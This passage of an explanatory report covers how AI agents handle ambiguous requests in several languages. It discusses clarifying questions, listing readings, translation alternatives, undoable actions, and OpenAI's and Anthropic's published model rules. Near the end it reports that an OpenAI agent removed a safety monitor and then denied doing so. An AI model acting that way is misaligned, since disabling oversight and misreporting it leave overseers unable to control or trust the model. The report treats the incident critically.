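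The benchmark tested 2024 models in two languages that have a great deal of training text, and both sides of each conversation used the same language. It doesn't cover a German speaker who receives a question in English, or two people communicating through a translator. For those cases, the best guide is the kinds of error that translation causes.

If a user writes in German, the agent should normally ask in German. The traveller's case is harder, because the message was in English but the mistake came from German. English is the natural choice, since the user can evidently read some of it, but the agent should avoid using "eventually" in the question because that would invite the same misunderstanding.

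Switching to German might settle the matter faster, because a German speaker will not confuse "eventuell" with a word for "later". But a German address doesn't prove that someone speaks German, and a colleague may be reading the same messages. The agent may also be less reliable in German, as agents were in every other language that Caciolai and colleagues tested. If earlier messages were in German, the agent can ask in English and add the German word as a hint: "Are you still deciding whether to cancel (eventuell)?"

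Asking about the word itself is even riskier when messages pass through a translation layer. If the layer has turned the traveller's German "eventuell" ("possibly") into "eventually", a question about what "eventually" means may reach the traveller as a question about "schließlich" ("finally"), a word they never wrote. Asking whether to cancel now or wait avoids this.

Short replies can also mislead. "Noch nicht" translates easily as "not yet", but a traveller could say it whether they plan to cancel next week or haven't decided. Negative questions are particularly risky. If an agent asks a Japanese speaker "You don't want me to cancel?", a reply of "hai" ("yes") normally means "that's right, don't cancel". An English-speaking reader, or a model that receives only the word "yes", could take it as permission to cancel.

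People often confirm an interpretation with a bare "yes", which is also risky because if the translation layer has garbled the interpretation, the user has confirmed something they never saw. An either-or question gives some protection, because "yes" doesn't sensibly answer it, so the agent can tell that something went wrong. Numbered options give more protection, since a reply of "2" leaves almost nothing to mistranslate, although the options themselves still have to be translated correctly.

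Dates are useful for the same reason, if the agent writes the month as a word. "03/04" means 3 April to a German reader and 4 March to an American, and a traveller who agrees to the wrong date could lose the room a month early.

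## When is it better to give several readings or state an assumption?

Even a well-worded clarifying question makes the user reply before getting anything back. Hedging gives the user something immediately, and it can take three forms.

An agent can answer under each reading. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, it can give the dates of both the London premiere and the general release. It can also choose one reading and state the assumption. If a manager asks for "the significant differences between our two branches", the agent might list the three largest and add, "I took 'significant' to mean large, and haven't tested whether chance could explain them."

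The agent can also keep the ambiguity in its output. If a user dictates for the minutes that "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the agent can record those words without deciding whose proposal it was. This works if readers will know whose it was or don't need to, but it works badly if someone has to act on the minutes, because nothing warns them that the sentence has two readings.

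### Training a model to list readings

Models are not naturally good at answering under each reading. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to do it. The model writes up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. In one example, a user asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model writes a database query for each reading. It labels each query in plain English so that a user who can't read the queries can still choose between them.

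Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a request and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When a request is ambiguous, a response's score is the share of the valid answers it includes, so a response with two of the three valid answers scores 2/3. When a request is clear, the score is the share of the response's answers that are right, so one right answer and three wrong ones score 1/4. The training data needs only a list of valid answers for each request, not a written description of each reading.

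They tested the method on AMBROSIA's database requests and on Abg-CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. They also tested the model trained on AMBROSIA, without further training, on AmbiQT, a second set of database requests. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous requests for which each model gave every valid answer.

| Model | Abg-CoQA | AMBROSIA | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
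| Qwen3 4B, with instructions only | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, with instructions only | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate correct responses | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the rewards | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

Much larger models did poorly on AMBROSIA with instructions alone. GPT-5.4 found every valid answer for 16.0% of the ambiguous requests at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5%. Giving the untrained small model each request ten times, with no mention of ambiguity in its instructions, never produced all the valid answers for any request.

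The penalty for inventing readings worked less well. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, only 40.7% of the trained model's answers were right, barely changed from 40.6% before training. On clear AMBROSIA requests, the figure rose from 18.8% to 74.7%. One likely reason for the extra readings is that training didn't penalize them on ambiguous requests, which outnumbered clear ones three to one. This imbalance was deliberate, because with the original mix of mostly clear requests, the model learned to give a single answer, and its score on ambiguous AMBROSIA requests fell from 74.1% to 9.2%.

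Saparina and Lapata argue that giving too many readings is safer than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable when an error would be serious, but a person who asks a clear question and gets three answers has to work out which to ignore.

Three annotators also checked whether the readings explained the answers. They judged each pair of reading and answer from 30 ambiguous requests per dataset, and found the two compatible in 90.0% of judgments on Abg-CoQA and 91.7% on AMBROSIA. They judged compatibility even when the answer was wrong, so the result shows that the readings describe the answers well, but not that a user could have meant each reading. The study didn't test whether users prefer this format to being asked a clarifying question.

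The limit of five readings suits these datasets, where ambiguous requests have two or three valid answers on average. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and one has 41. For requests that vague, Saparina and Lapata suggest asking a clarifying question.

### When a list is too long

Even a list of fewer than five readings can be tiresome. For the film request, the trained model produced five readings, four of which meant the same thing. Software could remove such duplicates by running the queries and comparing the results. Far-fetched readings are harder to filter out. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested open models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models often missed plausible alternative meanings, and when told to explain the ambiguity, they tended to produce meanings that people would consider far-fetched.

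How inconvenient a list is also depends on how the user receives it. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, point out that several answers are awkward on a small screen or by voice. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to choose between guessing, asking and giving several answers. Its reward was the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each question and each word. If a list adds 20 words and raises expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worthwhile when the penalty is less than half a point per word.

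When the penalty per word rose from 0.1 to 5 points, the share of conversations in which the trained model gave several answers fell from 28.9% to 9.5%. For Gemini 3 Flash, which had the same penalties in its instructions but no special training, the share fell only from 67.4% to 58.1%. Gemini was more accurate than the small trained model but lost more points for long answers than it gained from accuracy. Berant and colleagues told the models the penalties, whereas a real assistant would have to infer them, for example from whether the user is typing at a desk or speaking while driving.

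Listing readings first can also help a model that is going to ask a clarifying question. Saparina and Lapata had the untrained small model write clarifying questions for AMBROSIA requests, then simulated the possible replies and had the model answer each one. It recovered every valid answer for 8.4% of the requests, and for 59.5% when it first saw the trained model's list of readings. The best version with questions reached 63.4%, which was still worse than simply giving the list. But the comparison favours lists because it counts how many readings the answers cover, while a real user wants only one. Saparina and Lapata recommend combining the two by offering the readings as options and letting the user type something else.

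### When a translator can keep an ambiguity

Keeping the ambiguity takes no extra words, but it isn't always possible in translation. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026), which contains the sentence about Ravi and Mohan, argues that a translation should stay ambiguous when the source text is truly ambiguous and the target language allows it naturally. German allows this here, since "sein Vorschlag" can be either man's proposal. A translator who writes "Mohan's proposal" without evidence from the context adds a fact that the source text doesn't contain.

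Other languages require the translator to choose between words. *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* gives the example of "blue", which has different Russian translations for light and dark blue, though English speakers don't consider the word ambiguous. *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (2024) gives another example, "date" (the fruit), which has several equivalents in Farsi. If the context doesn't show which word is right, the translator can sometimes paraphrase, and otherwise has to ask, show alternatives or state an assumption.

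Common ways of scoring translations may discourage keeping an ambiguity. COMET, an automatic score trained on human ratings, compares a translation with both the source and a human reference translation. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. Replacing the reference lowered COMET's score more than ten times as much, on average, as replacing the source. If the reference attributes the proposal to Mohan, a translation that leaves the question open could therefore score lower. The experiment used unrelated sentences rather than ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show how much lower.

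### Showing alternative translations

Google Translate was among the early products to show alternative translations. Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the service would now translate the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". It had previously given only one translation, which tended to be masculine for "doctor" and feminine for "nurse".

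Google Translate had difficulty producing feminine and masculine translations that differed only in gender. According to Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, the first version failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible queries because it generated them separately and they often differed in other ways. A newer version translated once, rewrote the result with the other gender, and checked that nothing else had changed. From Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English, this reduced the share of translations with an unsupported choice of gender by at least 90%. When the service showed two translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

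A sentence that mentions several people can need more than two versions. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations, because each person could be a man or a woman, and a sentence with *n* such people has 2<sup>*n*</sup>. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces one translation with switchable words instead of listing them all. The system links each switch to a person in the English sentence, so changing the secretary from "el secretario" to "la secretaria" also changes "enojado" (angry) to "enojada". With a suitable interface, a user could choose each person's gender without knowing Spanish grammar. The method relies on the versions being identical apart from gender, so it wouldn't suit "coach", whose two meanings, a bus and a trainer, may need different sentences.

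More recent products cover other kinds of ambiguity. DeepL announced its Clarify feature in March 2025 (The Star, *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context*, 2025). Clarify asks users about ambiguities such as gender, formality, date formats and words with several meanings. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes grouping the questions so that a user doesn't have to specify the same lawyer's gender repeatedly. Google Translate now offers alternative phrasings with tips on when to use each (Sheets, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, 2026). The tips matter because someone who can't read Spanish can do little with two unexplained Spanish phrases.

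### What helps people who can't read the translation

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four ways to help such people. In the study, 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance, each with a machine translation. They decided whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to check it, then decided again after seeing one type of feedback. Half of the translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

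One group of participants saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish text, and a second read a language model's short assessment of the translation. A third saw a back-translation, which is the Spanish translated back into English. The last group saw a table of questions about the content, each answered once from the original English and once from the back-translation. Mismatched answers suggested an error. The results table gives percentages of all decisions.

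| Feedback | Right after feedback | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Written assessment | 69.3 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Back-translation | 71.6 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Question table | 76.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |

Every aid except the highlights improved decisions significantly. The highlights marked words that participants couldn't read, and the group that saw them reported the most mental effort. The question table did significantly better than the highlights and the written assessment, but its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. In every group except the one with written assessments, people were better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

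This suggests that an agent should show users the content of a translation in their own language instead of an opinion about its quality. Back-translation can miss a wrong sense, as can a clarifying question sent back through the same translator. If "titles" is wrongly translated as "cargos" (job titles), for example, "cargos" may be translated back as "titles". The question table has the same weakness because half of its answers come from a back-translation. A question such as "Where should the agent look for the word 'Research'?" might expose the error, but only if the answer does more than repeat "titles".

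The study used artificial errors in one language pair and didn't separate wrong word senses from other mistakes. It also tested only people who could read the original. The Spanish-speaking neighbour, who sees only the translation, would need something else, such as a note in Spanish about any doubtful word.

### Drafts, previews and steps the user can undo

An agent can give two dates for a film, but some readings call for actions it can't combine. It can't both delete a file and keep it, or both discuss the parking motion on Thursday and postpone it. It can still prepare for each reading before it acts, for instance by drafting an agenda for each meaning of "table" without sending either.

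Saparina and Lapata suggest that agents could pursue several readings at once, though they didn't test this. Doing so is safest while the agent is only reading or drafting. For example, an agent unsure whether "titles" means event headings or job titles could run both searches. If only one search finds anything, that is strong evidence of what the user meant, and if both find the same events, the agent doesn't need to mention the ambiguity.

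A preview shows the user what an agent is about to do. Before deleting contacts, for example, the agent could write "This will delete two contacts, Ana Ruiz and Tom Reed" and wait for approval. A user who meant only one of them can catch the mistake even if the agent hasn't noticed the ambiguity, whereas the agent would have to notice it to ask a clarifying question. But a preview that needs approval interrupts the user as much as a question does, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

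When an action can be undone, the agent can take it without waiting for the user to reply. It can move a file to the recycle bin, reserve a bus with free cancellation, or schedule an email to go out in an hour. The user needs to know how to reverse the action and by when: "I've moved the file to the bin, which empties in 30 days." Undoing a step may not undo its effects on other people. An agent can withdraw a meeting invitation, but some guests may already have changed their plans.

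### Will the user read it?

Previews and stated assumptions depend on the user noticing a mistake. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that users will. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

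The people who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with mistakes. They were especially likely to accept a mistake when a question had covered that part of the decision. So if an agent asks whether the traveller has decided to cancel and then assumes a date, the traveller may be less likely to check the date.

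In a pilot for the study, only six of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement. If users missed wrong assumptions that often, stating one in the hotel example would cost about €44 on average, compared with €8 for asking. The planted mistakes in the pilot were not labeled, so people would probably catch wrong assumptions more often if the agent pointed out its assumptions.

A user is more likely to notice a doubtful detail if the agent puts it first and describes the result. "I kept your room" is harder to overlook than a note about the word "eventually" below a page of travel advice. Before an irreversible deletion, the agent can require the user to choose the contact by name, because a user can click "OK" without reading the preview.

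## What do developers' published rules tell models to do?

A stated assumption protects only the users who notice it, so a model's default behavior matters a lot. Some developers publish rules for that behavior. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, last updated on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

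### OpenAI's default in conversation

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to respond to unclear intent with "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, and to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". A robust answer holds up under more than one reading, such as one that gives both release dates for the Harry Potter film. The usual response is therefore to cover more than one reading or guess, and the model judges when to add a question.

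Another OpenAI rule tells the model to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and to avoid trivial clarifying questions. This works for most requests but is risky with false friends. The average person who writes "eventually cancel the hotel booking" means "later", but a German speaker may mean "possibly", from the German "eventuell". OpenAI also tells the model to consider context and the user's history, so earlier messages in German could point to the second meaning if the model recognises that they are relevant.

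The rules are stricter when the user may have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not". The model should then lean towards asking for confirmation before doing anything with serious consequences. A model following this rule would not have noticed the error in the German maths question that lost its "not" in translation, because nothing in the question's wording looked wrong.

The same caution applies when it is unclear where an instruction came from. OpenAI's examples in this part of the 2025 Spec involve malicious text, such as a hidden command in an article the user pasted. None involves translation, a false friend or a user writing in a second language, although a translation layer also puts words the user never wrote into a request.

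### The default for agents

OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Under these rules, an agent should be cautious when a user's goals are unclear and minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. These costs resemble (1 − *p*)*L*, the average loss from a wrong guess, but include only losses that nobody can undo.

Before a long task, the agent and the user should agree on what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for flights, a hotel and local transport for a business trip to London. The agent first lists what it plans to book, says it will assume non-stop flights, and proposes a budget of $4,000, which the user never mentioned. It then asks whether to go ahead. Because the agent states its assumptions in one message, the user can correct them all before it spends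 any money.

In another example, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails. The agent suggests archiving them instead so that the user can get them back. OpenAI therefore wants agents to consider a safer step even when the instruction is clear.

OpenAI also sees a risk in asking too often, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may get used to approving everything, including the one step they should have stopped. If the agent remains uncertain, it may make reasonable assumptions, as long as the result would be acceptable in every plausible scenario. In the hotel example, keeping the room for now comes closest to meeting that condition, though a user who meant "later" might have to pay a late fee.

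Agents working without supervision have to fill in some details themselves, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as expected behaviour as long as the agent controls its side effects. The 2025 rules also require every agreed scope to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope, so its permission to act runs out if nobody answers its question.

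### What changed in October 2026

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, and OpenAI calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the others. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". That should help the German traveller, whose literal words are misleading.

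OpenAI also warns, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides" what they really want. So a model may infer that the traveller meant "perhaps", but it should not treat that inference as the traveller's decision.

Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. When a question is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading if possible. It should also ask for clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

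An example described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) seems open to this criticism. An agent pays invoices automatically, but if the bank details have changed, it asks the user first. Changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud, so most people would check them, but a false friend comes with no such warning sign.

The example comes from a new section on using memories and earlier conversations. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. It should also separate what the user said from what it has inferred. It is a fact that the traveller has written in German before, but the model is inferring that "eventually" means "perhaps". Because a cancellation is costly, the model should tell the traveller about this inference.

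KIberblick also reports a rule that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions. Using the German messages to interpret "eventually cancel" in the hotel request does not override the instruction, because the messages are evidence of what it means. A model could misapply the rule by treating "eventually cancel" as the explicit instruction and the messages as only context.

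### Can a business forbid questions?

The business that deploys a model, often called the operator, may not want it to ask questions. OpenAI calls this business the "developer" and ranks its instructions above a user's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec keeps this order, with developers directing their applications within OpenAI's boundaries and users directing the work within the developers' constraints.

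Each of OpenAI's own rules also has a rank. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as a "guideline" in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule, and even an implicit cue can override them. A business could therefore turn off clarifying questions with a one-sentence instruction.

There are good reasons to let a model proceed without asking what an ambiguous instruction means. OpenAI notes that a model reached through its API can't tell whether there is a human user at all. The output may go to another program that expects a date in a fixed format and would fail if it received a question instead.

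A ban on questions doesn't cancel the rule about side effects, because an agent can avoid an irreversible step without asking anything. In 2025 that rule had the highest rank, "root", so neither developers nor users could override it. The October 2026 version lowered it to user level. The 2025 definitions let both users and developers explicitly override a user-level rule, and Mowshowitz reports that the ranking system is fundamentally unchanged.

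By those definitions, an agent told only "never ask questions" should still keep the hotel booking and tell the user it has done so, while one told "cancel without confirmation" could cancel it. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion but relays an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers. Competition is a weak check here, because a customer who gets the wrong booking doesn't know that the business forbade the model to ask the question that would have prevented it. A customer who can't read the confirmation may not even notice the mistake.

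The same ranking affects the language of a reply. If a business tells its agent to answer in English and a customer writes in German, the business's instruction comes first. But the model should also consider why the business gave the instruction. It may have wanted a consistent style without thinking of customers who write in German. If so, an English reply that repeats the crucial question in German might suit both the business and the customer.

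### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. The 84-page document applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-purpose models. Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that its main intended reader is Claude itself. The constitution gives Claude the reasons behind the values it is meant to adopt.

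Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. He thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened despite OpenAI's new set of values, because OpenAI also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious.

Each approach has an advantage for ambiguous requests. With ranked rules, a business can look up whether it may turn off clarifying questions. OpenAI defended written defaults similarly in 2025, arguing that a model would be less predictable if it had to work everything out from broad principles. But no list of rules will cover every false friend, and a model taught why hidden assumptions are harmful may better handle a false friend that nobody foresaw. This is an argument about design, and only a test on the same requests would show which company's models handle ambiguity better.

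### Asking by default or assuming by default

The case for asking the user is that they usually know what they meant, while the model can only estimate it. If the model guesses silently, the user doesn't learn that the instruction had more than one possible meaning.

Wrong guesses also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. A model that always takes "eventually" to mean "later" will be right for most people who write in English, so its average accuracy will look high, but it may misread the same German speaker every week.

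The case for guessing rather than asking is that most guesses are right and a draft is easy to correct. Suppose nine guesses in ten are right, a question takes the user 20 seconds to answer, and correcting a bad draft takes a minute. Asking every time then takes 200 seconds for each mistake it prevents, more than three times as long as fixing the draft. A draft can also help users who haven't made up their minds, since someone who can't say how formal a letter should be may know once they read one.

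OpenAI's rules mostly tell models to make assumptions in conversation rather than ask, and to be more cautious as actions get harder to undo. This is a reasonable compromise, though it depends on users being able to see what is wrong with an answer. It fits the finding that GPT-5.4 made fewer wrong assumptions when told always to ask, but its conversations became much longer.

### When the user cannot read the output

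Suppose an English speaker asks a model for a letter in Spanish to book a coach, meaning a trainer, and the model writes one booking a bus. The user can't read the letter, so they send it and learn of the mistake when a bus company replies. The draft would have taken a minute to correct, but the user couldn't tell it was wrong.

This strengthens the case for asking, since the user can answer "A bus or a trainer?" in English. Stating an assumption would also work if the model wrote it in English next to the letter, but a Spanish note inside the letter would be useless to the sender.

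The case for asking a clarifying question is weaker when the user can't read the question, when a translation layer may garble it, or when it concerns a language the user doesn't speak. For example, a user who knows no Spanish can't choose between "tú" and "usted", the familiar and formal words for "you". But the model can ask whether the person being addressed is a friend or a business contact, and choose the word from the answer.

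Some users don't know that their instruction is ambiguous. The argument that the user knows the answer applies to the German traveller only if the question is about what to do with the room.

### Do models follow the rules?

In both October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI wrote that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin reports that in the week before the latest version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That is a serious failure of honesty and oversight, but it isn't evidence about how the models handle unclear requests.

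OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced early results on how well models followed the rules. The results date from February 2025, seven months before OpenAI added the rules for agents, so they can't show whether agents follow those rules.

Under the 2025 Spec, a model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones, so a model released before 29 October 2026 may still be following older guidance on when to ask for clarification.

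KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalised an answer. Anyone can do this check, and the new rules require an honest and complete explanation. The explanation may reveal an assumption the model had identified, but it won't reveal a second meaning the model missed.

The closest non-English evidence comes from Meta's smartphone benchmark, where GPT-5.4 and every other agent did worse on ambiguity tasks in other languages than in English. The benchmark has its own criteria for when an agent should ask the user, so these scores don't measure whether agents follow OpenAI's rules.

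A rule to confirm every irreversible deletion might have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from deleting both American contacts. Advice to ask when a request is unclear would not have, because the model thought the translated request was clear.

Researchers could test the rules directly by having native speakers write the same requests in several languages, some with one plausible reading and some with two. Half the requests would call for an action the agent can undo and half for one it can't. The results would show whether the agent is more careful when a mistake would be permanent, and whether this holds in every language.
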